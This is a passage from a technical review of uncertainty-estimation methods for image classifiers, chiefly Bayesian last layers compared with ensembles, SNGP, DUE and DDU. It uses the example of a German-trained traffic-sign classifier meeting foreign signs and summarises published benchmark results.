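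To keep the computation manageable, SNGP passes φ through about a thousand cosine functions with fixed random weights and puts a linear layer with a Laplace approximation on top. SNGP is therefore a Bayesian last layer with transformed features, and it shares a weakness of linear layers. Van Amersfoort and colleagues show that its variance shrinks everywhere as the training set grows, even where there are no data. In their demonstration, the uncertainty in a gap between training points was wide with a thousand points, but with a million it was no wider than elsewhere. Their method, DUE (deterministic uncertainty estimation), instead summarises the training set with a few learned reference points, which keeps the uncertainty in the gap. On CIFAR-10, ten reference points were enough, and the network ran 3% slower than a standard one.

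### Density in feature space

Other methods keep the ordinary classifier and separately measure how common an image's features are in the training data. Gillis and Trappenberg describe two of them. Deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ) measures the distance from an image's features to the centre of each class. Deep deterministic uncertainty (DDU) fits Gaussian distributions to the training features. It treats low density as a sign of epistemic uncertainty and uses the entropy of the softmax to measure aleatoric uncertainty.

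Density needs no prior over weights, and it would flag the very bright German sign that the linear Bayesian layer accepts. But it gives a score rather than a probability, so the developer still needs a threshold. It can also flag a difference that doesn't affect the answer, such as an unusual frame around an ordinary stop sign.

Gillis and Trappenberg qualitatively rate DUQ, DDU and DUE level with deep ensembles at detecting unfamiliar images, and SNGP slightly lower. They rate the last-layer Laplace approximation, the simplest Bayesian last layer, near or below the ordinary softmax. They caution that these ratings are only indicative, because they combine studies with different networks and datasets.

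Distance and density methods need well-separated features at least as much as the Bayesian layer does. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) explains that both can fail through feature collapse, when the extractor gives a foreign sign nearly the same features as German signs and so places it in the densest part of the German data. The paper therefore constrains the extractor as well. *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization* (2024) builds the upper and lower limits on distances directly into the network and adds this design to DUQ. On a toy problem, this shrank the area of high confidence around the training data.

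### What the layer can detect at a border

Many of the features that identify a German speed limit sign may stay close to zero for an American one because it has no red ring. Small features produce small logits and little variance. As with the badly blurred German sign at (0, 0.1), confidence would be low, but nearly all of the uncertainty would count as aleatoric. The car would then wait for a sharper image, which would not help. If the digit features respond strongly instead, the classifier may label an American 50 as a German 50, which is in km/h rather than mph.

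"NO TURN ON RED" has no German counterpart, so uncertainty is the only correct response. Whether the layer produces it depends on how the extractor handles lettering, which it has learned very little about. The words may produce an unusual combination of features and a large variance, or they may produce features similar to those of a German sign. Even when the layer detects that the sign is unfamiliar, its output doesn't indicate what the sign means.

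The yellow diamond falls between these cases, and the layer can detect it only if the extractor keeps the pictogram.

No method that uses only the image can flag a British 50 sign as unfamiliar, however well the extractor preserves distances, because the sign's distance from the training data is zero and its density is high. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, define covariate shift as a change in which inputs occur while the relation between input and label stays the same. Here the relation changes, because the same picture means 80 km/h instead of 50 km/h.

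### Uncertainty about the lower layers' weights

A second objection is that a Bayesian last layer treats the extractor's weights as known exactly. A posterior over all the weights would include networks with the unit ReLU(p) and networks with ReLU(p − 4y), since both fit the German signs. If the plausible networks were split evenly between the two, the average confidence on the American sign would be about 86%, halfway between 73.6% and 97.9%. A 90% threshold would then flag the sign even though some of the networks had collapsed features.

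Wilson, van der Heide and colleagues (2026) tested how much the lower layers matter in *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?* They compared two Bayesian models built around the same trained network. Both replace the network with a linear approximation:

f(x, θ) ≈ f(x, θ̂) + J(x)(θ − θ̂)

θ̂ denotes the trained weights, and J(x) describes how the output for input x responds to small changes in them. One model lets all the weights vary, and the other varies only those of the last layer. The formula is exact for the last layer, where J(x) consists of the features.

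The theoretical part compares the two models' marginal likelihoods as the layers and the training set grow without limit in fixed proportion. In this comparison, varying all the weights has an advantage only when training examples far outnumber the features. This is common. ImageNet, for example, has 1.28 million images, or about 626 for each of ResNet-50's features. But the theory assumes random, untrained weights and random labels unrelated to the inputs. When Wilson and colleagues trained small networks, the last-layer model ended up with the higher marginal likelihood.

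The researchers made many copies of the weights, moved each to a random point near θ̂ and trained the linear approximation until the copies fitted the training data again. The copies give similar predictions on familiar inputs and different ones where the data leave the weights free. On seven of nine regression datasets, the last-layer model assigned the correct answers higher probability, though the difference was often smaller than the variation between runs. On four image collections, ranging from pictures of clothing to ImageNet, neither model was consistently better at flagging errors or unfamiliar images.

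The language test used GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter model, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The AUROC for detecting errors was 0.823 for the last-layer model and 0.842 for the full one, a gap within the variation over five runs. The last-layer model took 0.26 hours and 21 GB of memory, compared with 2.55 hours and 71 GB for the full one. This test did not include unfamiliar inputs.

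Wilson and colleagues conclude that epistemic uncertainty comes from how a network uses its features and not from the features themselves. Their comparison supports a narrower claim, because both models cover only small changes to one trained network. Suppose that network has learned the unit ReLU(p − 4y). The American sign gives this unit an input of 3 − 4 = −1, so its output stays at zero under small changes to its weights. The entries of J(x) for those weights are therefore zero, and letting the weights vary adds no uncertainty about the sign. Neither model includes the very different network that would have detected the pictogram.

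A deep ensemble can include both networks, because its members start from different random weights. Deep ensembles had the strongest results in the image tests, although they required too much computation to run on ImageNet. This fits the view that differences between extractors matter, but ensemble members also differ in their last layers, so the result doesn't show where the advantage comes from. Earlier evidence is also open to interpretation. Wilson and colleagues cite *On Last-Layer Algorithms for Classification*, by Brosse and colleagues (2020), as showing that last-layer methods match a fully Bayesian network, while Gillis and Trappenberg cite it as showing that randomly disabling units in the last layer alone brings only part of the benefit of doing so throughout the network.

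### Sparse data and the limits of a linear layer

In *Exact Bayesian layers via characteristic functions* (November 2026), Thompson, St-Onge and colleagues argue that a linear Bayesian layer cannot properly forecast uncertainty where data are sparse, because it can represent uncertainty only around boundaries that are straight in feature space.

The variance formula partly supports this criticism. Along a straight line between two points in feature space, φᵀSφ never exceeds the larger of its values at the two ends. No training sign lies halfway between the German priority signs at (2, 0.1) and the other German signs at (−2, 0.1), yet the variance there is 0.04, compared with 0.20 at each end. The Gaussian process from the earlier table would have a variance of 0.96 at the same point, close to its maximum of 1. A linear layer need not always miss gaps in the data, however, because the extractor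 can map a straight path between two images to a curve in feature space.

The experiment by Thompson and colleagues does not settle the question, because it did not test a linear Bayesian last layer. They fitted a curve to 30 points with a gap in the middle, using a network with a Bayesian ReLU layer, and compared three ways of calculating its uncertainty. Two methods that assume a Gaussian output underestimated the uncertainty in the gap, while their exact method matched a reference based on 100,000 samples. In a linear last layer, Gaussian weights give exactly Gaussian logits, so this particular error would not occur. Wilson and colleagues did test a last-layer model on a toy curve, and its uncertainty grew with distance from the training points, much like the full model's.

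### When the prior does harm

A posterior over the whole network includes the lower layers' uncertainty, but it can make predictions worse. Izmailov and colleagues sampled such a posterior with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. Their Bayesian network classified 44% of heavily pixelated CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 69% for a standard network, although the Bayesian network was more than five points more accurate on clean images.

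The cause is the same effect that made the Bayesian layer uncertain about the American sign. In MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the corner pixels are always black, so their value is zero and their weights never affect the training loss. The posterior for these weights is therefore the same as the prior. If noise brightens the corners of a test image, each sampled network multiplies the noise by large random weights and passes the result to later layers. In a standard network, weight decay has pushed these weights to zero, so the noise has no effect. Izmailov and colleagues prove that Bayesian networks have this problem whenever some combination of the inputs is constant in the training data.

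Deep ensembles largely avoid the problem because they average standard networks, and a Bayesian last layer avoids the worst of it. Izmailov and colleagues note that models linear in their weights are typically safe because their average prediction matches that of the trained weights, just as averaging left the label unchanged in the two-class example. This is a reason to leave the lower layers fixed.

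The layer can still produce unnecessary doubt. Suppose someone puts a black sticker on a German priority sign, giving it features (2, 3). The right answer is still "priority road", but the confidence is 73.6%, so a car that requires 90% confidence would ignore the sign. The layer cannot distinguish a meaningless sticker from an American pictogram, because the German data contain no evidence about either.

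Izmailov and colleagues propose a prior that is narrow in directions where the training inputs hardly vary. They apply it to the first layer, where it improves accuracy on most kinds of shifted images. Applied to the last layer in the example, the same idea would keep the yellow-diamond weight's prior variance at about 4 and cut the pictogram weight's to almost zero, because the German pictogram feature is always 0.1. The network would then ignore unfamiliar variation in that feature, so the stickered sign would get 98% again, and the American one would too, without any warning.

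### A prior that adapts to the new sign

Slavutsky and Blei (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts*, object to the fixed prior for a different reason. They argue that a new input is evidence even without a label, whereas an ordinary posterior stays the same whatever sign the car encounters next. If a feature was constant in training and then varies, its weight could matter in ways the training data gave no reason to consider.

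Their prior therefore depends on the new input as well as the training inputs. With two classes, including the new input multiplies the plausibility of each setting of the weights by p(1 − p), where p is the probability of "priority road" for the new sign under those weights. This factor is largest at p = 50%, so it raises the relative plausibility of weights that give a probability near 50%. For the American sign, the factor is 0.105 for the weights (2, −2), 0.018 for (2, 0) and 0.00005 for (2, 2).

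Multiplying the example's posterior by this factor lowers the confidence in the American sign from 74% to 55%. Confidence in the German sign falls only from 98.0% to 97.6%, because the data leave the weights little room to produce a different answer.

Calculating a new posterior for every sign would be slow, so Slavutsky and Blei train a second network that takes the new input's features and the average training features and produces the mean and variances of the last-layer weights. To give this network examples of shifted data, they draw many small random samples from the training set, some of which differ noticeably from the whole by chance. They prove that, with enough samples, at least one will probably resemble the shifted data, provided that the training set contains every kind of input in the shifted data. A training set of German signs does not meet that condition for an American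 road, because it contains no yellow diamond with a cross.

They also argue that distance from the training data can be a poor guide. A classifier trained only on examples near the boundary between two classes may do well far away from it, while one trained only on extreme cases may fail near the boundary. In six image tests, their method was more accurate than SNGP and DUE. The tests were small, with 500 or 5,000 training images and a simple network, and a tenth of the training images came from the shifted kind. The method also works on top of a fixed extractor, so if that extractor gave the American sign the same features as the German sign, the method's confidence would be 97.6% for both.

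## Results on shifted images

Most experiments on uncertainty use photographs of animals, vehicles and everyday objects, and they are of two kinds. In the first, researchers distort the test photographs step by step and check whether confidence falls as fast as accuracy. The right answer is still one of the known classes, as with a German sign in fog. In the second, they show the network things that belong to none of its classes, as with an American sign, and check whether it is more uncertain about these than about familiar images. A method can do well on one test and badly on the other.

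### Corrupted photographs

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, ran the best-known test with distorted images. They trained networks on clean photographs from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, then applied 16 kinds of distortion, such as noise and blur, to the test photographs at five strengths each. They measured the expected calibration error on each of the 80 distorted copies of each test set.

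The comparison included two early last-layer methods. One was a variational last layer that gave each weight an independent Gaussian. The other was last-layer dropout. Dropout switches off random units, repeats the prediction many times and averages the results; the last-layer version switched off only features. The deep ensemble had ten networks.

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
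|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 12.7 | 28.8 | 10.2 | 16.4 |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9 | 18.0 | 7.2 | 12.9 |
| Last-layer dropout | 13.6 | 29.2 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Variational last layer | 13.5 | 27.5 | 10.6 | 14.8 |
| Dropout in all layers | 3.4 | 17.4 | 4.3 | 10.9 |
| Deep ensemble | 3.7 | 11.0 | 3.2 | 5.3 |

(Calibration error in percentage points over the distorted copies. A quarter of the copies had an error above the upper quartile.)

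Every method got worse as distortion increased, but the deep ensemble held up best. Temperature scaling worked well on clean and slightly distorted photographs but lost much of its advantage on heavily distorted ones, as expected, since it was fitted to clean images. The variational last layer barely differed from a standard network. Ovadia and colleagues conclude that both last-layer methods did worse than the standard network on shifted images, although last-layer dropout had a clearly lower calibration error on ImageNet.

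Extra random draws made little difference to the poor last-layer results, so too few draws cannot explain them. A more likely explanation is that distortion often moves an image's features to a place that the training data covered well. Suppose dirt hides so much of a German priority sign that its features change from (2, 0.1) to (−2, 0.1). The Bayesian layer from the running example would then be 97.9% confident in "any other sign", because many training signs had exactly those features. The error comes from the feature extractor, not from uncertainty about the last layer's weights.

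Each member of a deep ensemble has its own feature extractor, and these may not all misplace the dirty sign in the same way. The ensemble's larger size alone does not explain its success. When Ovadia and colleagues doubled the number of filters in single networks, neither accuracy nor calibration improved under medium or strong distortion.

The ranking was different on MNIST's handwritten digits, where a variational posterior over the whole network did best when the digits were rotated or moved. This method was hard to get working on larger problems. Results on digits are therefore a poor guide to how methods will rank on photographs.

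### New cameras and later years

Artificial blur may not resemble the changes in images that occur when a classifier is in use. *Beyond Deep Ensembles* (Seligmann, Becker and colleagues, 2023) used naturally occurring shifts instead. One task was to name the animal in camera-trap photographs, with 182 possible species and test photographs from cameras at new sites. Another was to identify land or building use in satellite images from years outside the training data. A third was to recognise which of 1,139 genetic treatments a cell had received, using images from new batches of the experiment.

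In all three tasks, the classes stayed the same while the images changed, as they would for a German car on unfamiliar German roads. The tests included the last-layer Laplace approximation, which Ovadia and colleagues had not covered. The researchers also used a signed calibration error, accuracy minus confidence, which is negative for an overconfident classifier. The usual error treats overconfidence and underconfidence alike, but overconfidence is more dangerous in a car that relies on confident answers.

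Last-layer Laplace was the best-calibrated single-network method on the camera-trap images. On the satellite and cell images, it was overconfident and significantly less accurate than most of the alternatives. Drawing more samples raised its accuracy only slightly, so Seligmann and colleagues blame the approximation itself. A developer who had tested it only on the camera-trap images would have misjudged it on the satellite images.

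Ensembles were much more accurate and much better calibrated than single networks on these image tasks, even though every member started from the same pre-trained network and only the random starting weights in the last layer differed. Making each member Bayesian as well added little.

The results were different on two text tasks, for which Seligmann and colleagues fine-tuned DistilBERT, a pre-trained language model, to recognise toxic comments and to predict the star ratings of product reviews. Ensembles brought almost no benefit, perhaps because their members started with such similar weights that their final weights were nearly the same too. A variational last layer was among the most accurate methods on both tasks, but it was no better calibrated than the standard network, and on the reviews it was significantly more overconfident. DistilBERT is a transformer, a design that image classifiers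 now use too, so ensembles might also disappoint in a sign classifier fine-tuned from a large pre-trained transformer, but two text tasks are not enough to tell.

Seligmann and colleagues also compared each method's predictions with those of a reference posterior over all the weights, sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. On clean and corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs, the standard network was furthest from the reference, and last-layer Laplace was only slightly closer. This shows that the layer changes the predictions little, but larger changes would not necessarily improve them, because the reference posterior itself does badly on some corrupted images, as Izmailov and colleagues found with heavy pixelation.

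### Photographs of unknown things

A last layer has a better chance with images of a new kind, because these may combine features in ways the training data never did. But in early tests by Ovadia and colleagues, both last-layer methods did worse than a standard network when classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 were shown pictures of house numbers.

A year later, *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* gave more reason for optimism. On a two-class toy problem, a network with a last-layer Laplace approximation was confident near the training points and uncertain elsewhere, much like one with a Laplace approximation over all the weights. The standard network stayed confident everywhere, with or without temperature scaling. Kristiadi and colleagues also report good results for Laplace approximations on common image networks with more than two classes, which their theorem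 doesn't cover. But the theorem concerns inputs extremely far from the training data, and house numbers and foreign signs aren't that far away.

Harrison and colleagues also tested images closer to the training data. They trained a large residual network on CIFAR-10, which has six classes of animal and four of vehicle. The unfamiliar images were either house numbers or photographs from CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-100 photographs are much harder to tell apart from the training data, since a wolf looks like a dog and a bus looks like a truck.

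| Method, trained on CIFAR-10 | Calibration error on CIFAR-10 | AUROC, house numbers | AUROC, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 2.8 | 0.946 | 0.893 |
| Variational last layer, trained with the extractor | 2.2 | 0.969 | 0.900 |
| Variational last layer, added afterwards | 2.4 | 0.943 | 0.895 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 1.0 | 0.965 | 0.898 |
| SNGP | 1.7 | 0.960 | 0.902 |
| Deep ensemble | 1.1 | 0.947 | 0.914 |

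On house numbers, the standard network ranked 5.4% of the pairs wrongly, meaning that it gave the familiar photograph the higher uncertainty. The jointly trained variational layer cut this to 3.1%, while the ensemble made almost no difference, at 5.3%. On CIFAR-100 photographs, which resembled the training data, the ensemble did better than the variational layer. The standard network ranked 10.7% of the pairs wrongly, the variational layer 10.0% and the ensemble 8.6%. The variational layer therefore removed over 40% of the standard network's ranking errors on house numbers but only about 7% on CIFAR-100.

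The gain on house numbers may not come from uncertainty about the last layer's weights. When Harrison and colleagues added the same kind of layer to an already trained feature extractor, the AUROC was 0.943, no better than the standard network's 0.946. Training the layer and the extractor together also changes the features, and better features may explain the gain. A developer who adds the layer to an existing sign classifier may therefore not see the same improvement.

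Similar caution applies to the Laplace result. A last-layer Laplace approximation rarely changes the predicted class, yet its accuracy was 96.3%, compared with 95.8% for the standard network. The approximation was probably applied to better trained networks than those in the standard network's row, which may explain some of its advantage.

The generative version of the variational layer did worse, with an AUROC of 0.804 on the CIFAR-100 photographs. Re-estimating its feature distributions after training raised this to 0.893, the same as the standard network's.

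### Better ranking with worse calibration

Harrison and colleagues then swapped the datasets, training on CIFAR-100 and using CIFAR-10 photographs as the unfamiliar images that resemble the training data. Here the Laplace and standard networks had the same accuracy, 80.4%, which makes the comparison between them fairer.

| Method, trained on CIFAR-100 | Calibration error on CIFAR-100 | AUROC, house numbers | AUROC, CIFAR-10 |
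|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 10.7 | 0.799 | 0.795 |
| Variational last layer, trained with the extractor | 4.0 | 0.849 | 0.791 |
| Variational last layer, added afterwards | 6.3 | 0.843 | 0.804 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 21.0 | 0.834 | 0.811 |
| SNGP | 3.0 | 0.846 | 0.798 |
| Deep ensemble | 4.1 | 0.812 | 0.814 |

This time, the variational layer helped with house numbers even when it was added after the network was trained, so uncertainty about the last layer's weights can be useful by itself. On the similar photographs, the jointly trained version did slightly worse than the standard network.

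Last-layer Laplace improved both rankings but nearly doubled the calibration error, from 10.7 to 21.0 points. At least part of that error must be underconfidence, because a network that was overconfident throughout would have had an average confidence of 101.4%, 21.0 points above its 80.4% accuracy. If it was underconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 59%.

A prior variance that is too large would have this effect. In a car, the classifier's uncertainty would separate foreign signs from German ones fairly well, but its confidence on German signs would be too low. With a 90% confidence threshold, the car would ignore many German signs that the classifier had read correctly, a problem that AUROC does not measure.

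The developer could fix the calibration on German signs by choosing a smaller prior variance or applying a temperature below 1. Either change would also raise the confidence on American signs. But the temperature would barely change the ranking, so the developer could keep the improvement in AUROC and set a new threshold.

### What this means for a foreign sign

An American warning sign has the same shape and colour as a German sign and stands in the same place beside the road, so it is closer to the CIFAR-100 photographs in these tests than to the house numbers. On such similar images, the last-layer methods changed the AUROC by between −0.004 and +0.016, compared with gains of up to 0.050 on house numbers. A Bayesian last layer might therefore be more helpful for flagging an advertising board that the detector has mistaken for a sign than for flagging a real sign from another country.

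These figures are averages over thousands of photographs. Results for a particular sign can be much better or worse, depending on the features the extractor has learned. But a developer who has not tested the classifier on American signs has little reason to expect more than the small average gain.

### A broader comparison in 2026

In *probly*, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) present a software package for uncertainty methods and use it to compare more than twenty of them under the same conditions. They trained a small residual network on CIFAR-10 and fine-tuned ResNet-50 on ImageNet, with three runs per method. For each training set, they distinguish "near" unfamiliar images, which resemble the training data, from "far" ones, such as close-ups of textures.

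| Method | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 0.872 | 0.912 | 0.777 | 0.779 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.874 | 0.919 | 0.788 | 0.803 |
| Variational last layer | 0.812 | 0.861 | 0.683 | 0.708 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.868 | 0.901 | 0.785 | 0.821 |
| SNGP | 0.847 | 0.884 | 0.752 | 0.767 |
| DDU | 0.899 | 0.935 | 0.681 | 0.798 |
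| Ten last layers on one extractor | 0.502 | 0.498 | 0.681 | 0.733 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.901 | 0.928 | 0.783 | 0.820 |

(All figures are AUROCs. The Laplace row is evidence about Laplace approximations in general, not necessarily about the last-layer version.)

The variational last layer did worse than the standard network in all four columns, which contradicts the results of Harrison and colleagues. The two groups used different networks and different scores. Harrison and colleagues used the largest average probability, whereas Hofman and colleagues used the mutual information, the epistemic part of the uncertainty. Hofman and colleagues also used diagonal covariances on ImageNet, which leave out correlations between weights.

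On CIFAR-10, the variational layer may well have been weak at detecting unfamiliar images mainly because it was scored by epistemic uncertainty. Hofman and colleagues also ranked the images by total uncertainty and measured how accurate each classifier became as it declined to answer more of its most uncertain cases. The variational layer did as well as the standard network on CIFAR-10 (0.994 against 0.993, where 1 is perfect), so its total uncertainty was useful even though its epistemic uncertainty was a weak signal for unfamiliar images. Computing both scores from the same trained layer on the same unfamiliar images would settle whether the choice of score is the main reason.

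The Laplace approximation was slightly worse than the standard network on CIFAR-10 and better on ImageNet, where it matched the deep ensemble. Temperature scaling does not model epistemic uncertainty, but it had a higher AUROC on ImageNet's near images than either the Laplace approximation or the ensemble. With many classes, it can slightly change how images rank by confidence. AUROC gains of about 0.01 over a standard network are therefore weak evidence that a method captures epistemic uncertainty.

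The "near" collections also vary widely in difficulty. ImageNet has two, and one of them, SSB-hard, consists of the classes that are easiest to confuse with the training classes. On SSB-hard, the Laplace approximation had an AUROC of 0.700 and the ensemble 0.717. On the other collection, NINCO, the Laplace approximation reached 0.870 and the ensemble 0.849. SSB-hard is probably the better comparison for a yellow diamond sign that looks like another yellow diamond sign, and even the ensemble ranked more than a quarter of its pairs wrongly.

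### Deep ensembles as a competitor

Deep ensembles have remained among the best methods since 2019. Hofman and colleagues found that no method was best at everything, but they recommend ensembles for good results across several tasks.

Their results also help show where the advantage comes from. One of their methods trains ten separate last layers on a shared extractor. On CIFAR-10, its AUROC for near images was 0.502, about the same as guessing, whereas ten separately trained networks reached 0.901. The loss of a linear last layer has a single lowest point, so ten layers trained on the same features probably ended up almost identical. A Bayesian last layer avoids this because its prior keeps the weights spread out where the data constrain them little. But the comparison suggests that an ensemble's useful disagreement comes from its different extractors, which last-layer methods lack.

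The drawback of an ensemble is that the car must store several networks and run all of them on every sign. Ovadia and colleagues found that five networks bring most of the benefit of a larger ensemble, but they still take five times the computation of one. A Bayesian last layer adds only a few percent. In the tests by Hofman and colleagues, training took about 3 hours for a single ImageNet model and about 25 hours for an ensemble.

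For developers who lack the resources for this, Hofman and colleagues suggest DDU, which measures how common an image's features are in the training data. DDU did as well as the ensemble on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet's near images its AUROC was 0.681, far below the standard network's 0.777, so it looks like a risky choice for foreign signs. Gillis and Trappenberg rate DDU favourably, but their rating may depend on which image collections the underlying studies used.

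### Which score to read

The same set of predictions can give different results depending on how the developer turns them into an uncertainty score. Hofman and colleagues recorded the lowest and highest probability that the ten networks in their deep ensemble gave each class. Their score was the gap between the highest and lowest entropy among all sets of class probabilities within those limits. This raised the AUROC on CIFAR-10's near images from 0.901 to 0.918 without further training, a bigger gain than Harrison and colleagues got from adding a variational last layer to a standard network.

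A poor uncertainty score can also make detection worse even when the model's predictions are good. Hofman and colleagues replaced entropy with a simpler measure, one minus the largest probability, and split it into aleatoric and epistemic parts in the same way. The epistemic part is zero whenever every draw gives the same class the highest probability, even if one draw is 51% confident and another 99%. For the Laplace approximation on CIFAR-10, switching from entropy to this measure lowered the AUROC on near images from 0.868 to 0.689. The variance-based split did nearly as well as entropy there, at 0.864, but on ImageNet's NINCO collection it scored 0.758 against 0.870 for entropy.

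Raina and Schmah (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, recommend using the logits instead of the probabilities, because the softmax discards the logits' overall level. They averaged the logits over 500 sets of weights drawn from a posterior over the whole network, and used the largest average as a measure of familiarity. They also tried scores based on the distance between an image's average logits and those of the training images.

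When the networks were trained on only 500 handwritten digits and pictures of clothing served as the unfamiliar images, the entropy of a standard network's softmax had an AUROC of 0.524. Mutual information from the Bayesian network reached 0.816, the entropy of its average prediction 0.831 and the largest average logit 0.917. Scores based on average logits also tended to do best in the other tests, including one with 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. The training sets were deliberately small, which favours Bayesian methods because the prior has more influence. The ranking on digits may also not carry over to other images.

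This advice does not apply to a Bayesian last layer. When only the last layer's weights are uncertain, averaging the logits gives the same logits as a standard network, so Raina and Schmah's score would rate the German priority sign and the American warning sign equally familiar. Averaging over whole networks is different because each draw computes different features. With a Bayesian last layer, all the new information is in the spread of the logits, so a developer needs a score that reflects this spread, such as mutual information or the confidence after averaging the probabilities.

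## Results on traffic signs and driving data

Most research on foreign road signs measures how accurately a classifier reads them, and much less measures whether its confidence falls when it misreads them. The accuracy results at least show how large the problem is.

### Accuracy on foreign signs

Zhao and colleagues built TS-1M by merging traffic sign images from many countries. It contains about 1.27 million images in 454 categories. Roughly 293,000 of the images are copies of others that have been rotated, brightened, blurred or otherwise altered. The researchers trained 19 models on it. On the ordinary test images, ResNet-50 was right 92.6% of the time and CLIP 95.3%. CLIP is a network that first learned to match photographs with their captions, and it labels a sign by finding the category name whose features are closest to those of the image.

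The researchers then tested the models on ten sign collections, leaving each one out of training before testing on it. For the German test, for example, they retrained every model without the German benchmark or any German images from other sources. One collection covers the whole world, so for that test they left out only the collection itself. Across the ten collections, accuracy averaged 89.0% for ResNet-50 and 93.5% for CLIP.

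The averages are 3.6 and 1.8 points below the ordinary results, but this is only a rough measure of how much accuracy drops on foreign signs, because the two tests used different images. ResNet-50 scored 94.9% on the held-out German signs, which is better than its ordinary result. Small images lowered accuracy about as much as foreign ones. ResNet-50 correctly classified 87.7% of ordinary test signs below 30 by 30 pixels.

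A German-trained classifier in Ohio would have a much harder time than the models Zhao and colleagues tested. With the American images removed, those models still had plenty of evidence about what a pictogram in a yellow diamond means, because countries such as Brazil and Indonesia also put warnings on yellow diamonds. Every test sign also belonged to one of the 454 categories, whereas the German classifier has no category for a Cross Road sign. And CLIP's original training data probably included American road signs, so leaving out part of TS-1M could not remove their influence.

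*TSCLIP* (Zhao, Ma and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study by several of the same people, comes closer to the German car's situation. They trained models on only two collections and tested them on eight others, keeping 46 categories that many countries share, such as "stop" and "no parking". Their method, also called TSCLIP, retrains CLIP with descriptions of each sign's appearance and meaning. After every pass through the data, it mixes some of CLIP's original weights back in to preserve what the network learned earlier.

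| Model | Training signs | Average accuracy abroad | German signs | American signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Many countries (TS-1M) | 89.0% | 94.9% | 90.7% |
| CLIP | Many countries (TS-1M) | 93.5% | 94.3% | 95.5% |
| ResNet-50 | China and Slovenia | 51.9% | 60.0% | 21.2% |
| TSCLIP | China and Slovenia | 77.0% | 87.1% | 53.7% |
| ResNet-50 | Russia and United States | 65.2% | 65.4% | – |
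| TSCLIP | Russia and United States | 81.4% | 92.9% | – |

When trained on signs from China and Slovenia, ResNet-50 misclassified almost four out of five American signs, although all of them belonged to the shared categories. The number of countries is only part of the reason for the gap between 21.2% and 90.7% accuracy. The Chinese and Slovenian collections also had fewer than 18,000 images between them, and the categories were different. Zhao, Ma and colleagues give no accuracy for new signs from China and Slovenia, so it is unclear how much accuracy the model lost when it was tested on American signs instead.

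Comparing results for the same trained model is safer. The ResNet-50 that got 21.2% on American signs got 74.4% on Belgian signs, which look much more like Slovenian ones. But it got only 33.1% on Turkish signs, whose designs are also largely European, so image quality and other differences between the collections probably matter too.

In one comparison, training only a new last layer on CLIP's fixed features, using the Chinese and Slovenian signs, gave an average accuracy abroad of 22.2%, while retraining the whole network gave 72.3%. The training was only ten passes with small steps, which may explain part of the poor result. A Bayesian last layer on the same fixed features would usually choose the same labels as an ordinary one, so at best it could flag many of these errors, but it would correct few of them.

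Classifiers can also misread similar signs from a neighbouring country, or redesigned signs from the same country. *Comparing the Machine Readability of Traffic Sign Pictograms in Austria and Germany* (2021) reports that accuracy drops considerably on pictograms whose design differs from those in the training data, and far more for some classes than others. In a test across two Austrian designs, accuracy on the "truck trailer" class fell to 1.13%, mainly because the models classified the trailer as an animal-drawn vehicle.

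Neither TS-1M nor the TSCLIP tests measure uncertainty, so readers cannot tell from the published figures whether the ResNet-50 that misread most American signs had low confidence on nearly all of them or high confidence on most.

### Unlisted signs in video

In *You can have your ensemble and run it too* (2023), Meding, Bodin and colleagues measured uncertainty on real signs, but they did not test a Bayesian last layer. They used the Zenseact Open Dataset, which has 446,000 labelled signs from several European countries. Their unfamiliar signs came from a category called "not listed", a mixture of destination boards and rare special signs that they kept out of training. They therefore tested a shift to new types of sign, not to a new country.

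They wanted to reduce the computation that deep ensembles need so that a car could run them. A camera records the same sign in many frames, so the car can run one network of the ensemble on each frame, in rotation, and average the predictions over time. This takes no more computation than running a single network. They tested the method with five ResNet-18 networks on sequences of 11 frames, which cover about two thirds of a second.

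| Method | Accuracy on listed signs | Calibration error (points) | Listed and unlisted signs told apart | The same, after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network, one frame | 94.9% | 0.21 | – | – |
| One network, 11 frames | 97.3% | 2.88 | 89.5% | 91.6% |
| Five networks in rotation | 97.6% | 2.25 | 91.9% | 91.9% |
| Five networks on every frame | 97.6% | 2.25 | 91.9% | 92.0% |
| Dropout | 97.1% | 4.03 | 91.0% | 91.4% |

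(Accuracy and calibration error are for temperature-scaled networks. The last two columns give the share of sequences that an entropy threshold put on the correct side.)

Running the networks in rotation worked almost as well as running all five on every frame. But most of the gain in accuracy came from using several frames, which a single network can do too. The extra frames made calibration worse, probably because averaging lowers confidence while accuracy rises, and the researchers had chosen the temperature for single frames.

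Averaging over frames also made unlisted signs easier to detect. On one frame, a single network's entropy rose only a little for these signs, but over 11 frames its entropies looked much like those of an ensemble on one frame. This is probably because the network gives an unlisted sign different labels in different frames, so the averaged prediction spreads over several classes. Waiting for more frames may therefore help a car detect a foreign sign, though not identify it. Averaging would not flag the yellow diamond if the classifier labeled it "priority road" with near certainty in every frame.

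Temperature scaling closed most of the gap between one network and five. It can change the ranking of signs more here than it does for single images, because the probabilities are averaged across frames after the softmax. If a network is very confident in every frame but switches between two labels halfway through, its average is 50% for each label at almost any temperature. The average for a sign that gets the same label in every frame does depend on the temperature, so the order of the two signs can change.

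These detection figures are probably better than a car would achieve abroad. Meding and colleagues chose each threshold using half of the sequences, including some of unlisted signs, and tested it on the other half. A developer with no examples of foreign signs cannot choose a threshold this way. Copying one from another system would not work well either, since the best entropy threshold ranged from 0.71 to 1.61 depending on the method.

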